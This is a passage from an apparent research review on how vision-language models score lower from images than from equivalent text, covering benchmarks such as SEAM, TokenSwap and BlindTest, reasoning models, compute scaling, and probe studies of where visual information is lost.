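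Adding an image seems most likely to help when the text is hard for the model and the image is at least partly readable. In chemistry, 15 of the 21 models did better with both the image and the text than with the text alone, though many of the gains were small. Tokenizers split SMILES strings badly, so a drawing of the molecule can supply what the model missed in the text. In music, 19 models did worse with both. Most models can barely read sheet music, so it has less to add to the cleaner ABC notation. An image can help even when the model does worse with it than with the text, as with Llama 3.2 90B, which scored 14 points lower from drawings than from SMILES but gained 5 points from having both.

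Tang and colleagues are less positive. They stress that images mostly don't make up for models' difficulties with the text, and that on music and graph tasks, most models do better without images.

When given both the image and the text, all 10 closed models gave answers that matched their text-only answers more often than their image-only answers. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 84.4% and 58.0%. For 8 of the 11 open models, the combined answers matched the image-only answers more often. Gemma 3 27B was more accurate from text, but its combined answers matched its image-only answers on 57.5% of the questions and its text-only answers on 49.7%, so it gave too much weight to the image.

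Some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's losses from adding the image are hard to explain as distraction. In chemistry, it scored 83.6% from text alone, 81.3% from drawings alone and 68.8% from both together. Even if it had followed the drawing every time, it should have scored about 81%. A fault in the prompt or in answer extraction seems more likely, as does difficulty handling two inputs at once.

### More than two versions at once

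Fu and colleagues tested a method they call IsoCombination, which puts all the available versions of a problem into one prompt. They report that it improves performance on graph problems by up to 9.4 percentage points over the best single version. GPT-4 Turbo made that gain on maximum flow, where it solved 12 more problems out of 128. On the same task, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved three more and Claude 3 Opus solved two more.

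On connectivity, the other graph task they tried, all three models lost accuracy:

| Connectivity accuracy (%) | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.8 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Matrix | 80.5 | 50.0 | 82.0 |
| Story | 95.1 | 75.0 | 94.5 |
| All three | 83.6 | 52.3 | 85.2 |

The picture may not have caused this, because the combined prompt also included the matrix. Each model's combined score is only 2 or 3 points above its matrix score, as we would expect if the models mostly worked from the matrix and made little use of the easier story. Claude's 85.2% in particular is far from its image score. Testing a prompt with only the story and the picture would show the picture's effect. In physics and chemistry, which had only one text version, adding the picture changed each score by only one or two questions out of 75.

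Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compose and Fuse*, controlled the facts more tightly. A typical problem has the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple", and asks about Bob. The rule is always text, but the fact can be a sentence, a simple diagram or a spoken recording. They gave four small open models 1,000 four-option questions in each condition. When all three forms carried the same fact, the results were:

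| Accuracy (%) | Text | Diagram | Speech | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 95.9 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.0 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 98.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 95.0 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 94.8 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 96.6 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 84.1 |

Adding the diagram and the recording to the text lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average. Nearly all of this loss came from Baichuan and Phi-4, the two models that were worst at the diagrams and recordings. The other two handled all three forms well and lost almost nothing. As in IsoCombination, the diagram was not the only addition, so the recording may account for part of the loss.

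The models did better when each form gave a different fact that was enough on its own to answer the question. Average accuracy rose to 98.7%, 1.7 points above text alone, plausibly because a model that misses one fact can use another. They did worse when Wang and colleagues split a chain of facts, each leading to the next, across the three forms. With the last fact in text, accuracy was 12.8 points below the text baseline. But that baseline required only one step from one fact, so the loss may come from the longer chain as much as from the change of form. Testing the same chain entirely in text would separate the two effects. The models also had difficulty with rules that required a fact from each form.

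Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the early layers of the language backbone, where the model starts to combine its inputs. In each layer, attention weights set how much each token draws on the others. Making these weights more even in the early layers improved reasoning. The same change in later layers had little effect. This supports their view that the models weigh the sources badly from the start. They also repeated the redundancy test on IsoBench and found little or no gain over text.

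### When the score stays the same

Claude Sonnet 4's graph score hardly changed when it received the drawing along with the matrix. The model may still have understood the drawing. The matrix already contained every edge, so even a perfect reading of the drawing would have added no information. The score also had little room to improve, since the model got only 2.6% of the questions wrong from text alone. And the average could have stayed the same even if adding the drawing corrected some answers and made others wrong.

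Claude scored 41.4% from the drawings alone, so we know it reads them poorly. Without that image-only score, we could not tell from the combined result whether the model had read the drawing perfectly or never looked at it.

An experimenter could change the drawing to contradict the text and see which one the model follows. Wang and colleagues did this with their facts and found that models can favour one form over another. But a model that follows the text may still have read the picture correctly, so this test doesn't show whether it understood the picture either. A better test is to remove a fact from the text and leave it in the picture, as MathVerse did with its geometry problems.

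## Has the gap narrowed in newer models and in reasoning models?

Whether the gap has narrowed in newer models depends on the benchmark. On TokenSwap, which replaces words with pictures, the image-text gap fell from 22.0 points for GPT-4o to 8.5 for GPT-5.2. On SEAM, which uses chessboards, molecules, sheet music and graphs, the gap rose slightly from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and more than doubled over three generations of Claude.

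### Why the gaps don't form one trend

It's tempting to put the published gaps in order of date. Fu and colleagues found an average gap of 18.7 points for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, Tang and colleagues found 17.2 for GPT-5 in 2025, and Lau and colleagues found 2.1 for Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026. The gap seems to have almost vanished in a year. But the last figure comes from rendered text, while the other two come from plots, boards and diagrams. GPT-5 alone has gaps that range from 6 to 65 points:

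| GPT-5 accuracy (%) | Source | Text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered mathematics problems | Khaki and colleagues | 79.9 | 73.9 | 6.0 |
| Questions with pictures for words | Hua and colleagues | 95.2 | 85.6 | 9.6 |
| Specialist notations | Tang and colleagues | 80.4 | 63.2 | 17.2 |
| Word problems as cartoon scenes | Yuan and colleagues | 95.0 | 30.1 | 64.9 |

Showing a trend therefore requires testing several models on the same benchmark, and even then the gap can change for reasons that have little to do with images. The gap can't exceed 100 minus the image score, so a model that scores 94% from images has a gap of at most 6 points. If images always doubled a model's errors, a model that scores 70% from text would score 40% from images, a gap of 30 points. A better model that scores 98% from text would score 96% from images, so its gap would be only 2 points even though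 images still doubled its errors.

At the other end of the scale, a model that had been guessing on both versions may show a larger gap when it first becomes competent. Tang and colleagues designed SEAM to avoid both extremes by choosing wrong options that were plausible but not too close to the right one. For example, in questions about how far ahead a chess player is, the wrong options differ from the right one by amounts such as 300 centipawns (three pawns).

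### The gap grew across Claude models

| SEAM accuracy (%) | Text | Image | Gap | Gap as a share of text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5 | 56.0 | 10.5 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3 | 59.1 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.8 | 54.5 | 26.3 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 63.5 | 48.2 | 15.3 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 17.2 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.5 | 41.1 | 14.4 | 26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 65.3 | 13.4 | 17 |

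From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, text accuracy rose by 14.3 points while image accuracy fell by 1.5. Graphs contributed most to this difference, and only the text score improved on them. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 4.6 points lower from images than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference of about 147 of the 3,200 questions, which is too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 16.9 points higher than GPT-4o from text and 15.0 points higher from images, so the gap widened by only about 2 points. But if GPT-5's unusually low text score on graphs had matched Claude's 97.4%, the overall gap would have been 21.8 points, and the change since GPT-4o would have been closer to Claude's.

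These models improved more at solving the problems as text than at solving them from images, where some didn't improve at all. A growing gap therefore doesn't imply that a model's vision got worse. GPT-5, for example, is far better than GPT-4o on SEAM's images.

### How TokenSwap chooses its questions

Hua and colleagues built TokenSwap from MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked out words that a picture could replace, such as "cards", "aces" or "gas tank", and an image generator drew them. The researchers then used Gemini 2.0 Flash for three filters:

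- It judged whether each picture could replace its word without changing the meaning of the sentence.
- It answered each question twice, once in full and once with the replaced words deleted. The researchers kept only questions that it got right in full and wrong with the words missing.
- It captioned the pictures and answered the question with the captions in their place. The researchers kept only questions that it still got right.

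The second filter ensures that the pictures matter, but it can also inflate the gap. It keeps only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as a stand-in for the tested models, solved as text, and some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses. No filter requires Gemini to solve the version with pictures directly, and questions it could solve only with the pictures are excluded. The second filter also removes questions that Gemini could answer without the replaced words, which a model could get right even if it misread the pictures. The caption filter can shrink the gap, because it removes questions whose pictures are hard to recognise.

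Hua and colleagues repeated the second and third filters with GPT-5-mini to test how much the choice of filtering model matters, then retested nine models on the resulting 1,390 questions. The models stayed in the same order, but eight of the nine gaps grew. Gemini 3 Flash still had the smallest gap, but it rose from 4.2 points to 7.7, only 0.4 points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of any one gap.

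Some pictures are also unclear to people. Two annotators chose the intended concept for 213 pictures from four options and got 92.0% and 89.2% right. The researchers call this a conservative measure because the wrong options were often easy to rule out, but easy options make the scores too high. If a person had an independent 8% chance of misidentifying each picture, they would misidentify at least one in nearly a third of questions with an average number of pictures. The rest of the question would often make the meaning clear, and not every picture affects the answer. Still, nobody measured how well people answer the questions with pictures, so unclear pictures could account for much of a gap of 4 to 8 points.

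### Newer models lose less when pictures replace words

Across the 42 models, the gap averaged 19.6 points and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Most model families improved from one generation to the next, but not all:

| TokenSwap accuracy (%) | Text | With pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 69.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 76.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2 | 88.7 | 8.5 |
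| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 88.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6 | 91.4 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90.4 | 76.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.4 | 75.9 | 19.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.7 | 29.4 | 47.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 75.6 | 38.2 | 37.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.8 | 51.1 | 27.6 |

GPT-4o already scored 91.3% from text, so later GPT models had little room to improve on text, and any large gain on images would narrow the gap. This helps explain why TokenSwap and SEAM give different results for the same models. But the improvement is real, because even if GPT-5.2 had scored 100% from text, its gap would have been 11.3 points, about half of GPT-4o's.

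The gap narrowed most clearly in the InternVL models, whose scores with pictures rose by nearly 22 points while their text scores stayed between 75% and 79%, well below the maximum. In the Qwen family, the gap fell from 22.3 points for Qwen2-VL-7B to 14.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but rose again to 21.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Hua and colleagues also made a set of 73 GSM8K word problems with pictures, which require the model to write an answer instead of choosing one. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash solved every problem as text and missed only three or four with pictures. But Qwen3-VL-4B's gap was 32.9 points, compared with 18.4 on the MMLU questions. The nine models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets.

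### What causes TokenSwap's gap?

Pictures take up many more tokens than the words they replace, so the models might do worse because the input is longer. To test this, Hua and colleagues restored all the words and added blank white images of the same size as the pictures. In all nine models tested, accuracy stayed within 1 point of the text score. Longer input therefore can't explain the gap, although the blank images came at the start of the question, whereas the pictures interrupted its sentences.

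A second control replaced each word with an image of the same word:

| Accuracy (%) | Text | Images of words | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Seven of the nine models lost at most 7 points with images of words, but much more with pictures. For these models, passing information through the vision encoder does little harm by itself. The other two, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-1B, lost almost as much with images of words as with pictures, so their gaps probably have a different cause.

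Hua and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from errors in recognising what the pictures show. That is plausible, but a model could also recognise an object correctly and still miss the intended word. A picture of a gas tank, for example, might also suggest "car", "fuel" or "metal container". Picture quality matters as well. On 376 questions that had both generated pictures and pictures retrieved from a collection, models averaged 4.6 points higher with the generated ones, which contain fewer irrelevant details.

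The gap also tends to be larger in history, law and medicine than in mathematics and physics, where the numbers usually stay as text. For example, if a question asks about the weights of books on a shelf, a model can often calculate the answer without recognising the books.

### Does one gap predict another?

Eight models appear in both TokenSwap and SEAM. Those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.81 for text scores and 0.91 for image scores. But the gaps between their text and image scores are almost uncorrelated across the two benchmarks (−0.03). InternVL2.5-8B, for example, does 37.4 points better from text than from images on TokenSwap, but 1.3 points better from images on SEAM.

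Hua and colleagues take this to mean that the benchmarks measure different aspects of the gap. They may be right, but eight models are too few to establish that the gaps are unrelated. By the usual approximation, the data are compatible with any true correlation between about −0.7 and 0.7. Several of the eight also score close to guessing on SEAM, which leaves little room for a gap. None is a reasoning model. The comparison does show that a model with a small gap on one benchmark won't necessarily have a small gap on another.

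### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have an average gap of 10.1 points on TokenSwap, compared with 25.5 for the other models. The published scores reproduce these averages if the reasoning group consists of the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models plus four open models. The other group would then contain 22 open models and only four closed ones, all from the GPT-4 series. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of age, size and developer.

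Two pairs of Qwen models give a better comparison, because each consists of a standard version and a "Thinking" version of the same size:

| TokenSwap accuracy (%) | Text | With pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 52.3 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9 | 78.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.2 | 57.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8 | 80.8 | 12.0 |

The Thinking versions do better with text, but their improvement with pictures is larger, about 25 points. As a share of text accuracy, their gap is also about half as large, 12% or 13% instead of 26% or 27%. This is good evidence that something about the Thinking versions helps with pictures in particular.

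The Thinking models' advantage may not come from their written steps alone. Hua and colleagues asked three standard models to reason step by step, gave them worked examples, or did both. Accuracy rose in both formats, but the gap didn't shrink reliably. Step-by-step prompting widened it by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about as much for Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers infer that the advantage comes from training. However, a Thinking model may write far more than a prompted standard model, and may go back to check what a picture shows. Limiting both kinds of model to the same number of tokens would help separate the effect of training from that of longer output.

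Lau and colleagues provide a further comparison, with three models that other teams made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These teams used reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The tests were MATH-500 and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks about time, space and language, both as text and as rendered text:

| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | Gap | BBH, text | BBH, image | Gap |
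|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 58.3 | 5.5 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 10.4 |
| R1-OneVision | 55.3 | 50.5 | 4.8 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 4.6 |
| Vision-SR1 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 3.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 0.9 |
| Perception-R1 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 4.6 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 2.2 |

R1-OneVision, Vision-SR1 and Perception-R1 all have smaller gaps than the original model on both tests, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean the model improved. R1-OneVision's gap on BBH fell by 5.8 points, and 5.2 of those came from a lower score on text. Vision-SR1's gap on MATH-500 shrank, but its scores fell by more than 24 points in each format. Only Perception-R1 improved in both formats on both tests, and its gap on BBH fell from 10.4 points to 2.2. Its training also rewarded accurate perception, so the improvement may not be due to reasoning practice.

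SEAM's results are less encouraging for reasoning models. GPT-5, a reasoning model, has a slightly larger gap than GPT-4o, which isn't one. Longer reasoning may help a model work out what an everyday picture represents without helping it identify where notes sit on a staff.

### Size and training compute

Hua and colleagues fitted a line to the open standard models whose training compute is public, and found that the gap shrinks by about 2.8 points with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, closing a 25-point gap would take about a billion times as much compute. But compute accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the gap across models (R² = 0.253).

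The fitted line probably understates the benefit of scale because the smallest models are close to guessing when given pictures. InternVL3-1B scores 50.2% from text and 28.4% with pictures, and guessing would give 25%. Its gap couldn't be much larger however badly it handled pictures, so larger models have less of a gap to improve on. Dividing the gap by text accuracy partly corrects for this. The fit is then much tighter (R² = 0.811), and each tenfold increase in compute goes with a relative gap 7.9 points smaller.

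SEAM has the same problem. In all five pairs of open models from the same series, the larger model has the larger gap. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 4.7 points higher from images than from text, while the 72B version scores 7.2 points higher from text. The smaller models score so poorly from text that their scores from images can't be much lower.

Khaki and colleagues measured a gap of 5.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6.0 points for GPT-5 on rendered mathematics problems. These scores don't support their claim that the gap is larger for small models, although the relative gap is slightly larger for Qwen, at 8.4% compared with 7.5% for GPT-5. When they blurred, tinted and tilted the images to look like photographs of paper, GPT-5's gap grew to 7.3 points and Qwen's fell to 4.9.

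### The newest models

Lau and colleagues tested three newer models on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in both cases as text and as rendered text:

| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | Gap | GPQA, text | GPQA, image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 2.1 | 82.0 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 2.7 | 76.1 | 66.0 | 10.1 |
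| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 2.8 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 8.3 |

On MATH-500, these gaps are about half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 5.5 points, but text scores are now so high that even a 5-point gap would mean images caused a much larger share of the errors. Lau and colleagues stress that the gap is larger on the harder GPQA questions, but this may partly reflect the higher error rate on GPQA even with text. Relative to the error rate with text, images do more harm on MATH-500. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, they raise the error rate by about half on MATH-500, from 4.1% to 6.2%, but by less than a quarter on GPQA, from 18.0% to 22.2%. The other two models show the same pattern.

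The researchers also limited all models to 2,048 tokens per reply, which is short for models that can reason at length. If the three models write more when they see an image, the limit may have cut off some of their answers.

The chemistry benchmark *ChemArgus* (2026) tests models on real figures and on its creators' written descriptions of them. On whole problems, four models score lower with the figures than with the descriptions: Claude Opus 5 by 7.7 points, Kimi K3 by 7.0, Qwen3.8-Max by 6.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.5. Three others score slightly higher with the figures: Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2.0 points, MiniMax M3 by 1.1 and Grok 4.6 by 0.4.

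The paper attributes these differences to how well each model reads images, and argues that the written descriptions make the comparison fair. But a written description can give the model information it would otherwise have to read from the image, as some of IsoBench's did. Claude's results also fit the explanation poorly, because it does worse from the figures on whole problems but 3.2 points better from them on single steps. Small errors may add up over a long solution, or Claude may lose track of what the figure showed.

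Much larger gaps still occur on other kinds of image. On *MuSP-Bench*'s musical scores, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap is 24.5 points. There appear to be no published comparisons yet for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

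## Do models fail to see, or fail to use what they see?

Most of the problems discussed so far take several steps, so a wrong answer can come from misreading the image or from a mistake in a later step. A question such as "Do these two circles touch?" requires almost no steps after reading the image. When a model answers it incorrectly, the failure occurs between the image input and the first word of the answer, and researchers can examine the model's internal vectors to find where.

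### Seven easy tasks

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called BlindTest. The images show plain shapes, lines and letters, and the questions require almost no knowledge.

| Accuracy (%) | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do two bent lines cross (0, 1 or 2)? | 33.3 | 41.6 | 66.9 | 75.4 |
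| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 93.6 | 90.8 |
| Which letter of a word has a red oval around it? | 5.8 | 74.2 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
| How many overlapping circles are there? | 20.0 | 41.3 | 20.3 | 66.5 |
| How many overlapping pentagons are there? | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 77.7 |
| How many nested squares are there? | 25.0 | 55.8 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| How many rows and columns does a grid have? | 4.6 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 74.3 |
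| How many coloured paths join two stations? | 33.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
| Mean | 24.0 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 77.8 |

(Circles and pentagons count as one task.) With Claude 3 Sonnet included, the models averaged 58.1%. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

Some of these failures have little to do with visual perception. The overlapping-circles images show five to nine circles in two rows, like the Olympic logo. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted six or more circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. A model that always answered "5" would score 20%, almost exactly Gemini's score.

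The guessing rate for the two-circle task is also too low. The circles overlap at five of the 16 distances tested, just touch at one and have a gap between them at ten. A model that always answered "no" would be right at 11 distances when asked whether the circles overlap and at 10 when asked whether they touch, an average of 65.6%. GPT-4o scored only about 10 points higher.

### Prompts, sizes and spacing

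Bad prompts or small images could also produce low scores, so Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked each question in two wordings and drew most of the tasks in two or three sizes. In the two-circle task, images 384, 769 and 1,155 pixels wide gave similar results. Showing the models two solved examples first lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 91.7% to 77.9% and GPT-4o's from 72.7% to 68.0%.

Colour had more than the minimal effect the paper describes. Changing the circles from magenta and blue to red and black raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.1% to 86.9%, removing nearly half of its errors.

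Spacing greatly affected accuracy. With three spaces between the letters of a word, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the circled letter 95% of the time. When the circles no longer overlapped, both Claude models counted them correctly in at least 96% of the images. The models evidently understood the question and could count to nine, so the difficulty came from the crowding.

Gemini 2.0 Flash later scored 72.8% on BlindTest, and its "thinking" version scored 71.6%, so longer reasoning did not help. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) still uses the benchmark. Newer models have mixed results on similar tests. GPT-5 located every point in FUGU's scatter plots, but Qwen3-VL-32B, a strong open model from 2025, starts to miscount stones on a small board once there are more than five.

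### How a linear probe works

To find out whether the encoder had captured the answer, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on two small open models. They ran thousands of labelled images through each encoder without changing its weights, and averaged the patch vectors of each image into a single vector z̄. A logistic regression then estimated the probability that the circles overlap as

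σ(w · z̄ + b),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights w and the number b. The probe can do no more than weigh and add features that the encoder has already computed, so if it does well on new images, those features must contain the answer in a fairly direct form.

For the circles, the researchers used 8,880 images to train the probe, 1,110 to choose its best version and 1,110 to test it. They did the same with 6,300 images of crossing lines.

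| Accuracy (%) | Probe before projector | Probe after projector | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, lines | 99.5 | 99.6 | 33.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, circles | 99.8 | 99.7 | 73.2 |
| Phi-3.5-vision, lines | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.8 |
| Phi-3.5-vision, circles | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.6 |

On the lines, both models score close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while the probes are almost perfect. For these two details, at least, the results contradict the idea that the projector discards whatever is hard to put into words.

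A high probe score is weak evidence without controls. One control is to test the probe on images outside the range it was trained on. A probe trained only on circles with a tiny gap or overlap was also accurate at larger distances, but one trained on the larger distances did poorly on the tiny ones. Another control is to train the same probe on raw pixels, or on the output of an encoder with random weights. If it does just as well there, its score is little evidence of what the encoder has learned.

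Probes on the language backbone need a further control, because the backbone also receives the prompt. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) notes that a probe can overstate how much a model relies on the image unless researchers repeat the test without the image. In *Sophon* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, deleting the answer options from the prompt changed the probe's accuracy by less than 3 points, so the probe wasn't getting the answer from the options. The open VLMs in that study scored only 35% to 55% on a task even though probes could recover the answers from the models' encoders.

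### One encoder, with and without a language model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared four existing VLMs with their vision encoders alone, using photographs and paintings. Each VLM joins a different encoder to the same language model, Vicuna. The training that joined them changed only the projector, so the encoder inside each VLM was identical to the encoder on its own.

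Three of their six tasks involve matching points. One image has a single dot and another has four lettered dots, and the model has to choose the dot that marks the same part of an animal or object, a part with the same function (such as a handle), or the same spot in a scene photographed again. To solve these with the encoder alone, the researchers took the vectors u and v of the patches under two dots and computed their similarity,

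cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

then picked the lettered dot with the highest value. The other tasks are to say which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings matches the style of a third, and which of three or four pictures shows a different object. These are averages over the four encoders:

| Accuracy (%) | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
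| Same part | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 25 |
| Same function | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 25 |
| Same spot | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 25 |
| Closer object | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 | 50 |
| Art style | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 50 |
| Different object | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 25–33 |

On four of the six tasks, the VLMs scored about the same with the real images as with a blank one, or slightly worse. On the function-matching task, they scored about 16%, well below chance, even with the blank image, so either the correct answer letters are unevenly distributed or many replies were not valid answers.

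A drop is less surprising in the four VLMs whose language model had never been trained on images. But the researchers found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder to work with the rest of the model.

They then looked for where the information disappears. The same similarity test still worked on the image's vectors after the projector and through most of the backbone, though performance sometimes dropped sharply in the last layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt hardly helped. They also trained each component separately on 5,000 examples, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. Training the backbone gave the largest improvement on most tasks. They conclude that the backbone has the information but fails to use it.

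The fact that the information survives inside the backbone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it. Details of the image therefore tend to remain at the image's positions whether or not the model uses them. To affect the answer, they have to reach the position where the model writes it. FUGU's probes found much of the information missing from the vectors of the prompt's words. Both findings could be true if a model keeps the details in its visual tokens but doesn't pass them on.

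The encoder also had help that the VLM did not. The researchers gave the similarity test the dots' exact positions, while the VLM had to find five dots and read four letters before it could compare anything. For depth, they trained an extra network on labelled depth maps and gave it the outlines of the two objects. For art style, they supplied a formula for comparing textures. Training the backbone increased its attention to the dots and letters, which suggests that finding them had been part of the problem. It would be fairer to crop the area around each dot and ask the VLM which crops match.

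### Counting stones

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a tiny VLM from scratch to count the black stones on a 19 × 19 Go board that also had white stones. The model learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training images had at most 49 black stones. It counted perfectly up to 49 stones and was wrong every time from 50 onwards. It therefore failed at 50 because its training images stopped at 49, not because the board became too crowded to see.

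The researchers tested three hypotheses about the failure:

- The encoder can't tell the stones apart on crowded boards.
- The encoder registers the stones, but the sense of how many there are fades inside the backbone.
- The model keeps a sense of the quantity but can't turn it into the right number word.

For the first, they trained a probe f to decide whether a single patch holds a black stone, using only boards with up to 49. The "hidden number" is the sum of its decisions over all 361 patches:

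N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁).

If a board has 75 black stones and the probe finds 75 but the model answers 49, the vision error is 0 and the language error is 26. The probe made essentially no errors, even with 120 stones.

This rules out the first hypothesis for these boards, since the encoder registers every stone. But Pang and colleagues go too far when they say that the encoder represents the number of stones. Each stone fits exactly into one patch and looks much the same on a full board as on an empty one, so the probe only has to recognise one stone at a time, and the adding takes place outside the model. Masking the vectors of up to three stones did lower the model's answer by exactly that number, which shows that the model counts from these vectors. However, the researchers tested this only on boards with up to 49 stones, where the model could count anyway.

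Their evidence against the second hypothesis is more direct. They showed the model a board and a list of characters and asked whether the two had the same number of items. With more than 49 stones, the model still did better than chance, scoring over 70% for much of the range, although it could not name any of these quantities. A rough sense of quantity might be enough for that score if the unequal pairs differed by a lot. From 100 stones, the model did no better than guessing, which contradicts the paper's introduction, where it successfully compares 110 stones with 110 characters.

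Only the third hypothesis remains, and the wrong answers fit it. They cluster at 49 and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, or the model writes nothing. The model writes numbers digit by digit, and on its training boards an answer that began with 5 was always just "5". For a board with 53 stones, it may write the correct first digit and stop, which would explain the small numbers. If so, the answer "5" should be most common for boards with 50 to 59 stones, which would be easy to check.

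Pang and colleagues also claim that the model has separate systems for counting in images and in text. Their evidence is that in 73.6% of examples, the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that mattered for one task didn't overlap with those that mattered for the other. But according to the appendix, the model's language part has four heads, two in each of its two layers. If each task depended on one head chosen at random, the two choices would differ 75% of the time.

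Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar gap between its answers and the information in its encoder on 6 × 6 boards. Its counts from images got worse above five stones and were nearly always wrong once there were 15, while a probe on its encoder was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The researchers again fitted each stone to one visual token, which makes the board only about 192 pixels wide. Repeating the test with a larger picture would show whether the model fails at counting or at reading very small images.

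The paper concludes that more data alone won't solve the problem. The tiny model's results can't support that conclusion, because the model failed precisely on the quantities left out of its training images.

### Where people slow down

People count a few objects at a glance, but count larger groups one object at a time. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) proposes that VLMs lack this second ability. People move their attention from one part of a picture to the next, whereas VLMs do their step-by-step work in text.

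The study used human reaction time as a measure of how much step-by-step looking a task requires. In one experiment, people and four VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to find the one figure out of six that broke a geometric rule. Across 37 rules, the models were less accurate on those that took people longer (correlation −0.73). In another experiment, people and models counted one to eight shapes. When the shapes overlapped, people slowed down and lost a little accuracy, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. The study reports the same pattern for judging whether a rotated letter is also mirror-reversed.

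Reaction time also measures general difficulty. In the geometry experiment, human accuracy predicted the models' accuracy just as well as reaction time did, with a correlation of 0.75. People take longer to count overlapping shapes because they go through them one by one and because the edges are hard to make out. A better test would keep the shapes equally easy to see and vary only the number of steps.

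Budny and colleagues predicted that models would count overlapping shapes better when each had its own colour, because a model could then keep track of "the red one" and "the green one" in its written steps. The models did count better, which favours their explanation, but different colours also make edges clearer, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the models need a name for each shape.

### What a probe leaves open

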